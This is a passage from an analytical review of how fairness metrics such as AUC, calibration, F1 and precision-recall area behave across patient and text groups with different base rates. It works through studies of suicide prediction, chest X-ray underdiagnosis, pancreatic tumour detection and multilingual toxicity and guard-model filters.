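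The AUC of 0.599 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients is based on very few cases. The 21 visits before a death come from both halves of the data, so the test half probably had about ten. Several visits can precede the same death. Across the whole study, 768 people died after 3,143 visits, about four each, so the AUC may depend on two or three people. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an interval of about 0.41 to 0.79 for ten independent cases, much wider than the published one.

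The gap for patients with no recorded race is much more certain, because 313 of their visits were followed by suicide, and presumably about half of those visits were in the test data.

**Base rates and risk spread.** Neither gap comes from the base rate alone. When an outcome is this rare, the AUC depends almost entirely on how much people's risks differ relative to the average. If the scores were calibrated, the relative spread of risk would be less than half as large among patients with no recorded race as among White patients, and less than a third as large among American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Such large differences are possible, but it seems more likely that the health records lack the information to identify who is at risk in these groups.

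**Missing information.** Psychiatric News (2021) reports that Coley and colleagues suggested barriers to care, underdiagnosis and misclassified deaths as possible causes. The models relied on diagnoses, prescriptions, past visits and answers to a depression questionnaire. Someone with severe undiagnosed depression can have almost the same record as someone at low risk. Patients with no recorded race may have had less contact with the health system, which would leave other parts of their records incomplete.

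Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* reports AUCs of 0.775 and 0.786 for Black patients under the two models. But the tenth of visits that the logistic model ranked riskiest included only 10% of Black patients' visits that preceded a suicide (interval 0 to 23%), compared with 62% for White patients. Some of this difference is expected at a shared threshold, because the base rate was nearly five times as high for White patients. The small number of deaths makes it hard to tell whether the model also underestimated Black patients' risk.

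### Similar models with different results

Other studies have found much smaller differences. *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits* analysed 2,069,170 visits, 899 of which were followed by suicide within 90 days. Its model had an AUC of 0.823 and performed similarly across groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients*, which studied people with post-traumatic stress disorder who received opioids, found comparable results for Black and White patients. Medical Xpress' *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) mentions an audit of a suicide-attempt model used at Kaiser Permanente in Washington, which found no racial or ethnic disparities.

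The first two studies included only people who already had a relevant diagnosis. This may have removed much of the difference in who gets diagnosed, which would support the idea that missing information caused the gaps Coley and colleagues found. But the emergency study is weak evidence about small groups. If American Indian and Alaska Native patients accounted for the same share of suicides as in Coley and colleagues' data, they made only about six of the 899 visits.

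Predicting suicide attempts instead of deaths provides more cases. Healio (2023) describes a study in Northern California in which attempts followed 6.5 of every 1,000 mental health visits overall and 19.3 of every 1,000 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients. But the 9,093 visits followed by an attempt came from only 1,408 people.

The most direct evidence comes from *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024). The study tested published suicide risk models on 331,588 visits to an Indian Health Service unit in the southwestern US, where 94% of the patients were American Indian or Alaska Native.

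| Method | AUC, attempts within 90 days | AUC, deaths within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mental Health Research Network model | 0.81 (0.77 to 0.85) | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.92) |
| Vanderbilt University model | 0.68 (0.64 to 0.72) | 0.63 (0.46 to 0.80) |
| Existing screening | 0.66 (0.63 to 0.70) | 0.48 |

The first row uses separate versions of the network's model for attempts and deaths. The network also funded Coley and colleagues' study. The network's model and the Vanderbilt model ranked the same patients, with the same base rate and true risks, so the gap of 0.13 for attempts must come from the models and the information they used. Someone who had tested only the Vanderbilt model might have concluded that suicide attempts are inherently hard to predict in this population.

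Haroz and colleagues' results do not directly contradict Coley and colleagues'. Haroz and colleagues' data included patients with no mental health problems, which widens the risk spread and makes ranking easier, while Coley and colleagues included only mental health visits. The AUCs for deaths also rest on few people, since only 18 of the 36 suicides with enough earlier records followed a visit at which staff could have intervened. But the tribe's own surveillance system recorded the deaths, which may have reduced misclassification, and the unit's records included prescriptions from its own pharmacy. Better data may partly explain why the network's models did well.

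The same network's models did worse in Massachusetts. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) applied them to 755,322 visits, about 85% of them by White patients. The AUC was 0.67 in primary care and 0.65 in mental health care. The primary care model ranked this mostly White population less well than it had ranked American Indian patients. Risk spread may again be part of the reason, because the study included only patients with a mental health diagnosis.

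Retraining on local data raised the AUC to 0.76 in primary care and as high as 0.92 in mental health care. Some of this improvement is probably illusory, because Josselyn and colleagues divided the data by visit, not by patient. Visits before the same attempt could therefore appear in both the training and test data, and a model could do well by picking out patients who were also in the training data. This problem doesn't affect the AUCs of 0.67 and 0.65, which involved no retraining.

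They also report unfair performance for Black patients, including some detection rates of zero. But the test data contained only one Black patient with an attempt in primary care and 12 in mental health care. If a model misses the only such patient in a group, its detection rate there is zero, whatever its true performance.

### Unequal testing and false outcome labels

Every AUC so far depends on correctly recorded outcomes. Chang and colleagues study the effects of "disparate censorship", their term for doctors testing some groups less than others. Researchers often count untested patients as not having the disease, so an undertested group has more undetected cases among the patients counted as healthy.

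This can raise or lower a measured AUC. Group A, for example, again has 10 true cases in its low-risk half and 90 in its high-risk half. The score is exactly right, the test makes no mistakes, and only the choice of whom to test changes.

| People tested | Cases found, low-risk and high-risk halves | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 and 90 | 0.72 |
| Half of each | 5 and 45 | 0.71 |
| All of the high-risk half, a fifth of the low-risk half | 2 and 90 | 0.76 |
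| A third of the high-risk half, all of the low-risk half | 10 and 30 | 0.63 |

Testing fewer people at random halves the recorded base rate but hardly affects the AUC. The result in the third row could occur if doctors order tests because of the same warning signs that the score uses. Most cases that the score ranked badly would then go unrecorded, so the score would look better than it is. The result in the last row could occur if the people at highest risk also have the most trouble getting care.

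Two groups with identical true risks could therefore have measured AUCs of 0.76 and 0.63. As with arrest records, checking calibration against the same data wouldn't reveal the problem. A model trained on the data in the last row would give the high-risk half a risk of 6% instead of 18%, so none of them would get treatment if it starts at a risk of 15%.

Atrial fibrillation is vulnerable to this error because it often causes no symptoms, and doctors can find it only if they check a patient's heart rhythm. Suicide has a similar problem. If officials are more willing to record an ambiguous death as suicide when the person had a known psychiatric history, the recorded suicides will be the ones a model based on psychiatric records predicts best. A group with fuller records could then have an inflated AUC, which would exaggerate its advantage over other groups.

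The best protection is to test people regardless of their symptoms or scores. The Amsterdam researchers invited a random sample from each ethnic group and tested the kidneys of nearly everyone who took part. Doctors' decisions about whom to test therefore can't explain the gap between men and women there, although the shared cut-off for albumin still might.

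## Medical imaging models tested on matched patient groups

If a model wrongly marks an X-ray as healthy, the patient may wait longer for a doctor. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that models made this error more often for women, young people, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. Critics replied that differences in age, disease and record-keeping could produce the same pattern even if the model itself was not flawed, and later experiments settled part of this dispute.

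### The underdiagnosis study

The study used three public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford (223,648) and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (112,120). The researchers trained the same kind of neural network on each collection and on all three combined. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports.

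Besides scoring each disease, the models scored "no finding", meaning that the X-ray shows none of the diseases. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a disease whom the model labels "no finding". This is a false positive rate because "no finding" counts as the positive result. The models used the same threshold for all patients.

In MIMIC-CXR, the groups listed above had the highest rates, and people who belonged to two of them often had even higher rates. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the combined data. In ChestX-ray14 the pattern reversed, and men and people over 80 had the highest rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that small numbers may partly explain the reversal, and note that the hospital that supplied the ChestX-ray14 images admits only patients whose illness it is studying.

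The study shows the rates by group in charts. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) gives exact figures by race for similar models, with the threshold set to wrongly clear 20% of sick patients overall. In MIMIC-CXR, the models wrongly cleared 25% of sick Black patients, 19% of sick White patients and 17% of sick Asian patients. In CheXpert, the figures were 23%, 20% and 20%.

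Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that these errors are not random. A model that was simply less accurate for some groups would wrongly clear more of their patients and also raise more false alarms, but the groups with more wrongly cleared patients generally had fewer false alarms. The researchers consider this pattern consistent only with selective underdiagnosis. The pattern does rule out random error alone, but an exact risk score also produced it in the earlier threshold example, where the group with more false positives had fewer false negatives.

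The two sides of the COMPAS dispute reappear here. The model was more likely to clear a sick Black patient than a sick White patient. Yet from the published MIMIC-CXR figures, disease was slightly less common in the Black patients' scans that it cleared (about 36%) than in the White patients' cleared scans (39%). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar reversal for women and young people, and attributed it to the lower rate of disease in those groups. They still want equal underdiagnosis rates, because a sick patient whom the model clears is worse off however rare the disease is in that patient's group.

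### The critics' reply

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) object that the study could not separate bias in the model from bias in the data, though they do not claim that the models are fair. They say the groups may differ in characteristics such as age, in how common each disease is, and in how accurately doctors diagnosed them. In CheXpert, for example, 7% to 9% of X-rays of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. Bernhardt and colleagues expect a single threshold to give unequal results when groups differ this much.

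Different disease rates need not produce different underdiagnosis rates. The underdiagnosis rate counts only sick patients, so if their X-rays look alike in two groups, a model that cannot tell the groups apart will wrongly label the same share of each as healthy, however common the disease is.

Disease rates can still matter indirectly. Neural networks can estimate age from an X-ray, and one that has learned that young people are usually healthy may require stronger signs of disease to flag a young patient. Glocker and colleagues found signs of this in their model's internal representations of the images, where young patients clustered towards "no finding". The mix of diseases may also differ between groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that wrongly cleared patients were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion (fluid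 around the lungs). A group with more lesions and fewer effusions would have a higher underdiagnosis rate even if the model treated everyone alike.

The third difference, in diagnosis, is harder to deal with. Suppose 1,000 people in a group are sick, and doctors missed the disease in 200 of them. A model that detects 80% of disease, whether or not doctors found it, will wrongly clear 160 of the 800 people recorded as sick, a measured underdiagnosis rate of 20%. A second model detects 80% of the recorded disease but repeats all 200 of the doctors' mistakes. Its measured rate is also 20%, because those 200 people are recorded as healthy, but its true rate is 36%.

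Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that when test labels are faulty, a biased model may show no gap between groups, while a fair one may show a gap because it disagrees with the labels. But these disagreements would count as false alarms, and the under-served groups had fewer false alarms than others, so faulty test labels alone can't explain the 2021 result. Faulty labels could explain it if the models had learned from the doctors' mistakes to overlook similar disease in other patients too, which is what Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues mean by bias amplification.

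The labels almost certainly contain errors. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a comparison with radiologists in which the software's "no finding" label had an F1 score (a measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect) of only 0.76. It is less clear that the errors fall unequally on different groups. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists disagreed about equally often for most groups in CheXpert, with a larger difference by age, and concluded that label noise was probably not the main cause of the gaps. This finding is reassuring about random errors but less so about underdiagnosis, because radiologists who all overlook the same thing will agree with one another.

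Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) published a second critical comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, alongside the first. Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis*, a news item in The Pathologist, that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accepted several of the critics' points, including those about disease rates and automatic labels. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before using the models in clinics.

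### The same models on matched patients

Glocker and colleagues tested the critics' explanation by making the groups alike and measuring again, in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). The team included all three people who wrote the first reply. They drew new test sets from the original ones, choosing some scans more than once, so that White, Asian and Black patients were equally represented and had similar ages and disease rates. They did not change the models. Each cell in the table gives the result before and after matching.

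| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"No finding"** | | | |
| Sick patients wrongly cleared, CheXpert | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| Sick patients wrongly cleared, MIMIC-CXR | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| AUC, CheXpert | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.89 |
| AUC, MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.85 → 0.86 |
| **Pleural effusion** | | | |
| Effusions missed, CheXpert | 23% → 22% | 22% → 20% | 29% → 28% |
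| Effusions missed, MIMIC-CXR | 16% → 15% | 16% → 18% | 21% → 20% |
| AUC, CheXpert | 0.86 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.86 → 0.85 |
| AUC, MIMIC-CXR | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.91 → 0.90 |

For "no finding", matching removed the gap between Black and White patients in CheXpert and cut it from six percentage points to one in MIMIC-CXR. Matching made almost no difference for pleural effusion.

Matching the overall disease rate can't have produced the first result. It has the same effect as duplicating some sick or healthy patients, which leaves the AUC and both error rates unchanged apart from sampling error. Matching age, however, changes which sick and healthy patients are in the test. Suppose a model wrongly labels 40% of sick young people and 15% of sick old people healthy, whatever their race. If 20% of one group's sick patients are young, its underdiagnosis rate is 20%. If 40% of another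 group's are young, its rate is 25%. Giving both groups the same mix of ages closes the gap. Black patients in CheXpert were on average eight years younger than White patients, so age is the most likely reason the "no finding" gap shrank.

Matching patients on age can also change the AUC, for instance by narrowing a group's age range when the score partly reflects age. Here no AUC moved by more than 0.02, probably because the groups' ages overlapped heavily before matching.

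Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. The models did miss more effusions in Black patients, but they also raised fewer false alarms for them than for White patients (16% against 22% in the matched MIMIC-CXR data), and in that dataset the AUC was slightly higher for Black patients. This looks more like scores that are too low for Black patients than like poor ranking. Checking calibration within each group would help confirm this. The cause could be the model or something the matching left out, such as smaller effusions that are harder to see.

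The matched results are also less precise than they seem. CheXpert's test set had only 879 Black patients, and selecting their scans more than once during matching adds no new information. Yet the published interval for their effusion AUC narrowed from 0.85–0.88 to 0.84–0.85 after matching, presumably because the calculation treated repeated scans as new ones. The AUC gap of 0.02 between Black and White patients in the matched CheXpert data may therefore be due to chance.

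### The gap between young and old

Matching on age helps to explain the racial gap, but not the age gap. If Black patients are cleared more often because they are younger, then sick young people of every race are still cleared too often. Glocker and colleagues compared patients by race and sex but not by age, so their experiment doesn't address the 2021 finding about young people. They also didn't match men and women. In MIMIC-CXR, the model wrongly cleared 21% of sick women and 19% of sick men, both before and after matching.

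The age gap has persisted in newer systems. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on both images and text. The model's underdiagnosis rate in MIMIC-CXR differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80, several times the racial gap in Glocker and colleagues' data. Groups with higher underdiagnosis rates again had fewer false alarms.

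Separate thresholds could reduce this gap. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that they are hard to set for small groups, that the number needed multiplies when race, sex, age and insurance are combined, and that racial categories have unclear boundaries. These are good objections to thresholds by race but weaker objections to thresholds by age, because hospitals record age for nearly everyone and it divides patients into a few large groups. Thresholds by age would, however, produce more false alarms among healthy young people.

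### Changing the training data

Models may also do worse on some groups because they are trained on too few examples from them. This can't be the whole explanation, since women made up 48% of the images in MIMIC-CXR and still had a higher underdiagnosis rate than men.

Glocker and colleagues tested the effect of training data by training a model on each dataset and testing both models on both. Black patients accounted for 7% of the training scans in CheXpert and 18% in MIMIC-CXR. If having too few scans of Black patients caused the gap, the model trained on MIMIC-CXR should have a smaller one. But on CheXpert's test patients, both models wrongly cleared 23% of sick Black patients and 20% of sick White patients. On MIMIC-CXR's test patients, both wrongly cleared 25% of sick Black patients and 19% of sick White patients. For missed effusions, the gap was one or two percentage points smaller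 with the MIMIC-CXR model, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

The researchers take this as a sign that the gaps come from the make-up of the test sets rather than from model bias. The result is good evidence against a cause peculiar to one training set, but it can't rule out a fault that both training sets share. In both datasets, Black patients were younger and more often had no finding. A cleaner experiment would vary one group's share of the training data while keeping the hospital, the labels and the total number of scans the same.

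Other evidence on under-representation is mixed. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier study by members of Seyyed-Kalantari's team, found that most gaps were not significantly correlated with a group's share of the people with the disease, but a test with only a few groups would often miss a real correlation. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Larrazabal and others, which concluded that gender imbalance in imaging datasets produces biased classifiers.

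*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) tested training methods meant to keep a model from using signs of age, sex or race as shortcuts to a diagnosis. On patients similar to those in the training data, these methods narrowed the gaps in error rates with little loss of overall performance. This suggests that the gaps did not come only from which patients were in the test set. But the models with smaller error-rate gaps tended to have larger gaps in calibration, a trade-off we would expect from the impossibility theorems.

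Performance gaps between groups also depend on the model. A review, *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, reports results by Glocker and colleagues in which performance on "no finding" was about 7% below average for women, and performance on effusion was about 11% below average for Black patients. These figures seem to come from *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, which tested a large pre-trained model on the same CheXpert sample as the matching study. In the matching study, a model trained on CheXpert itself did equally well on "no finding" for women and men. Since the patients were the same, their base rates and true risks can't explain why the two models' results differ.

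Race can be predictable from a model's internal features even if the model doesn't use race to make its diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues predicted patients' race about as well with features from a network trained only on everyday photographs as with features from their X-ray model. The photograph network had learned nothing about disease or race in X-rays, so this kind of test can't show what a model relies on for its diagnosis.

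### Measures that move with the base rate

Some recent studies attribute gaps in performance between groups to scarce data, but measure those gaps with metrics that depend directly on the base rate. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that patients under 40 had the lowest F1 scores in three datasets (0.436, 0.622 and 0.339) and linked this to their small share of the data, although they made up nearly a third of one of those datasets.

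When F1 is used to judge a model,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of people correctly flagged, FP the number wrongly flagged and FN the number missed. Take a test that is right about 80% of sick people and 80% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people of whom 500 are sick, its F1 is 0.80. If only 100 are sick, it is 0.44, because most of the flags are now false alarms. Young people have less disease, so their F1 would be low even if the model worked equally well for them. Plain accuracy also depends on the base rate. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* points out that this matters especially because models usually do better on healthy people than on sick ones, in which case accuracy falls as disease becomes more common.

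The same problem affects *BenchX*, which tested 12 models for detecting pancreatic tumours on 85,355 CT scans from six groups of patients. It reports that the models do badly on young people and some racial minorities. In E-Coast, a US cohort, F1 rose steeply with age. *BenchX*'s tables also give the share of tumours found and the share of tumour-free scans correctly cleared, so we can work out the base rate in each age group. The table does this using the results of U-Net, a widely used model, and adds the F1 of an imaginary test that is right 75% of the time for everyone.

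| Age | Implied base rate | F1, U-Net | F1, imaginary test | Tumours found by U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or under | 8% | 0.25 | 0.33 | 100% |
| 21 to 40 | 20% | 0.41 | 0.55 | 63% |
| 41 to 60 | 43% | 0.64 | 0.72 | 70% |
| 61 to 80 | 86% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 76% |
| Over 80 | 99% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 86% |

Most of the rise in F1 would happen even if the model worked equally well at every age. In the youngest group, U-Net found every tumour and still had the lowest F1, though the percentages imply that this group had only two tumours. U-Net's performance did differ with age, but by less than F1 suggests. It missed 37% of tumours in people aged 21 to 40 and 24% in people aged 61 to 80, but cleared tumour-free scans equally well in both groups. *BenchX* suggests that younger patients' smaller organs make tumours harder to see.

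The comparison by race is much weaker. In a Stanford cohort called Merlin, many models had an F1 of zero for Black and Pacific Islander patients, which *BenchX* describes as a severe drop in performance. But the models found either none or half of the tumours in Black patients, and either none or all of those in Pacific Islander patients. Together with the other figures, this implies two tumours in the first group and one in the second. Although the benchmark is very large, that is too few to judge how well the models perform in either group.

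*BenchX* also reports an AUC, but in its comparisons by age, sex and race this figure is the average of the share of tumours found and the share of tumour-free scans cleared. That is the AUC of a yes-or-no flag at one threshold. It doesn't depend on the base rate, but unlike an AUC computed from the full range of scores, it depends on the threshold. In people aged 41 to 60, the ResEnc model found only about a third of the tumours and cleared 99.5% of tumour-free scans, which gives an AUC of 0.67. The model might rank those scans much better than that figure suggests.

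*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) avoids this by using the full range of scores, and it resamples the test set to balance the groups. But it compares each group's AUC with the AUC of the whole test set, and every group can fall below the overall AUC if pairs of patients from different groups are easy to order. Comparing the groups' AUCs with one another would avoid this problem.

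The type of scan can matter more than any of these patient characteristics. In a Californian cohort in *BenchX*, the most reliable model, MedNeXt, found 71% of tumours in scans taken in the venous phase, when injected contrast dye has spread through the organs, but only 14% in scans without dye. If doctors order different scans for young and old patients, scan type could explain part of the age gap in tumour detection. Matching patients on scan type and tumour size, as Glocker and colleagues matched them on age, would show how much of the gap remains.

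## Safety filters and detectors that apply one threshold to everyone

Automated filters for toxic or harmful text work much like risk scores. The filter scores each text, and a platform flags everything above a threshold, which is usually the same regardless of who wrote the text or whom it is about. But no later event, such as an illness or an arrest, shows whether the filter's score was right. The "outcome" is instead a label from human raters, who can disagree or be biased.

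### Precision and F1 when harm is rare

Precision, called positive predictive value in the COMPAS dispute, is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. The F1 score from the imaging studies combines the two, and it falls when the outcome is rarer, even if the system works equally well. Suppose a filter flags 90% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones.

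| Per 1,000 texts | 20% are harmful | 2% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts flagged | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 40 of 800 | 49 of 980 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.41 |

Base rates do differ this much between real groups of texts. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, collected raters' judgements of 1.8 million online comments. The raters judged 8% of all comments toxic, but 14% of those that mentioned women and 28% of those that mentioned homosexual people. The filter in the example would have an F1 of 0.73 for all comments and 0.89 for comments about homosexual people. If it wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless comments about homosexual people instead of 5%, its F1 for that group would fall to 0.73, the same as for all comments. Equal F1 scores can therefore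 hide a serious fault. Precision is useful for planning moderators' work, but neither precision nor F1 is suitable for comparing groups with different base rates.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it is roughly the average precision when the threshold is set at each harmful text's score in turn. Random scores give an area equal to the base rate. The area is 0.17 for the earlier Group A, with risks of 2% and 18%, and 0.65 for the variant with nine copies of each person who has the outcome, although the AUC is 0.72 in both.

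Many researchers nonetheless prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) to the AUC when the outcome is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found 424 papers that recommend it for this reason. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, they argue that the recommendation is wrong, and that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups with higher base rates.

Their proof uses the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, which is to swap a harmful text with the harmless one just above it. Every such swap raises the AUC by the same amount, but swaps near the top add more to the area under the precision-recall curve. Moving a harmful text from second place to first raises the precision at that point from 0.5 to 1, while moving one from 102nd place to 101st, with 50 harmful texts above it, raises it only from 0.500 to 0.505. Texts from a group with a high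 base rate tend to fill the top places, so improvements within that group usually add more to this area.

The theorem concerns two groups and a score that is calibrated in the group with the lower base rate. As that base rate approaches zero, the chance that the most valuable swap lies entirely within the other group approaches 100%. Because this extreme case doesn't establish how much a moderate difference in base rates matters, McDermott and colleagues also ran simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%. Choosing changes by the AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing them by the precision-recall area mainly helped the 5% group and, in the more realistic version, made the ranking in the 1% group worse. On four real datasets, results were mixed when the groups' base rates were close, but the bias tended to grow with the difference between them.

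A gap between groups in the area under the precision-recall curve may reflect only a difference in base rates, but developers who choose models by that area can also create a real gap in ranking performance.

### Three AUCs for texts that mention a group

Borkan and colleagues propose three AUCs for each group. A group here is the set of texts that mention certain people, not the texts those people write.

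- **The within-group AUC** compares harmful and harmless texts that mention the group. A low value means that the filter can't tell them apart.
- **The AUC for harmless texts about the group** compares them with harmful texts about anything else. A low value means that the group's harmless texts score too high, so a shared threshold will tend to produce false positives.
- **The AUC for harmful texts about the group** compares them with harmless texts about anything else. A low value means that the group's harmful texts score too low, so a shared threshold will tend to miss them.

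The last two are cross-group AUCs. Borkan and colleagues used all three to compare an early and a later version of Perspective, a public service that scores comments for toxicity. One test set had 77,000 simple sentences, half of them toxic, covering 50 identity terms. Each cell gives the early and later results.

| Term in the sentence | Within-group AUC | Harmless texts with the term | Harmful texts with the term |
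|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.43 → 0.91 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| gay | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| lesbian | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.67 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| straight | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.94 → 0.98 |

The early version almost always scored toxic sentences containing "homosexual" above harmless ones containing it. But it also scored a harmless sentence with that word above a toxic sentence without it 57% of the time. No single threshold could have worked well both for sentences with the word and for sentences without it.

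Even an exact score can have a low cross-group AUC when base rates differ, as in the earlier threshold example. Base rates don't explain the result here, because the sentences were simple enough to be clearly toxic or clearly harmless whatever the term. They are a more plausible explanation for the real comments, where toxicity is much more common in some groups and many comments are ambiguous. A calibrated filter would give an ambiguous comment a higher score if comments like it were more often toxic. Borkan and colleagues describe their AUCs as robust to differences in base rates, but this is true only if the score distributions stay the same among both toxic and harmless comments.

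Base rates did help cause Perspective's fault, though. In the training data, words such as "gay" appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments, and the model learned to treat the words as evidence of toxicity. The developers then added harmless examples containing those words. In the real comments, scores improved mostly for those under 100 characters, where the developers had added the most examples. Scores for short comments about Black and Asian people, for which they had added none, did not improve.

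The later version also kept much of the shift in scores. It still scored harmless sentences containing "homosexual" higher than other harmless sentences about 95% of the time. The three AUCs may not reflect such a shift if it is too small to push harmless texts above toxic ones.

### Telling the causes apart

An invented example shows how the measures respond to different causes. The scores of harmless and harmful texts follow two bell curves of equal width, and the filter again catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The first row describes everyone else's texts, and each later row changes one thing about a single group's texts. Changes in score are measured in standard deviations of each curve.

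| Group's texts | F1 | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | Within-group AUC | AUC, harmless texts about the group | AUC, harmful texts about the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change, 20% harmful | 0.86 | 5% | 10% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Only 2% harmful | 0.41 | 5% | 10% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| All scores one unit higher | 0.65 | 26% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| The two curves one unit closer together | 0.68 | 13% | 22% | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

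If only F1 and precision differ between groups, the base rate is the likely cause. If a group has more false positives but fewer misses, and its within-group AUC is normal, its scores are probably shifted upwards. A separate threshold for that group could then correct the error rates.

A low within-group AUC is harder to interpret because the group's texts may be more ambiguous, which would narrow their risk spread, or the filter may be worse at processing them. Comparing the filter's results with the judgments of people who know the language or dialect well can help distinguish these explanations.

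### Dialects and languages

The best-known early findings concern African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes two studies from 2019. Sap and others found that models trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. Davidson and others trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in all five.

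Some of the recorded difference came from the raters, though different base rates of offensive tweets could in principle also have contributed. Sap and others found that raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. A filter trained on the original labels could look perfectly calibrated while repeating the raters' misreadings, just as a crime model can be calibrated to biased arrest records.

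Newer studies find related problems in other language AI. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), the best emotion classifiers wrongly found anger and disgust more often in this dialect than in General American English, and two language models missed joy 3.5 to 4 times as often. Differences in how common each emotion is in the two dialects can't by themselves explain these emotion errors, because each error rate covers only texts with the emotion or only texts without it. Neither study's result shows how often current safety filters wrongly flag texts in the dialect.

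Sabadin and colleagues tested five current open systems in 11 languages. Three of the systems were guard models, which screen requests to chatbots. The harmful texts expressed hate without slurs or swear words. The harmless ones resembled hate speech, for instance because they quoted it to object to it. Native speakers had labelled the same texts, so the systems' results can be compared with human judgements. The table gives results for the two larger guard models.

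| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Hate missed | AUC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | Hate missed | AUC | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 0.84 | 61% | 1% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 0.81 | 64% | 4% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 0.59 | 69% | 16% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 0.54 | 57% | 40% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

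The last column averages the share of hateful texts that individual native speakers recognised and the share of harmless texts they cleared. This average equals the AUC of a yes-or-no flag.

The low AUCs for Arabic and Hindi are most likely a fault of the models. The share of hateful texts in each language affects neither the AUC nor the error rates, and native speakers could tell the hateful texts from the harmless ones. A simple shift in scores can't explain the Arabic results, because PolyGuard both flagged more harmless texts and missed more hate in Arabic than in English. In Hindi, both models flagged fewer harmless texts than in any other language, so a report that gave only false positive rates would make Hindi speakers look the best treated.

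Making the model larger helped mainly in languages where it already worked reasonably well. Between the smallest and the larger version of Qwen3Guard, AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi, while the average in the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

French is an exception. All three guard models did about as well as native speakers or better. But the native speakers scored only 0.70 and judged 55% of the officially harmless texts to be hateful, so the texts or their labels may be the problem.

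One of the other systems, an older kind of toxicity classifier, typically gave harmless texts a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a shared threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of the hate in French and 25% in Portuguese, and wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless texts in French and 58% in Portuguese. Separate thresholds could even out these errors, but they wouldn't make the classifier useful, because its AUC was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese.

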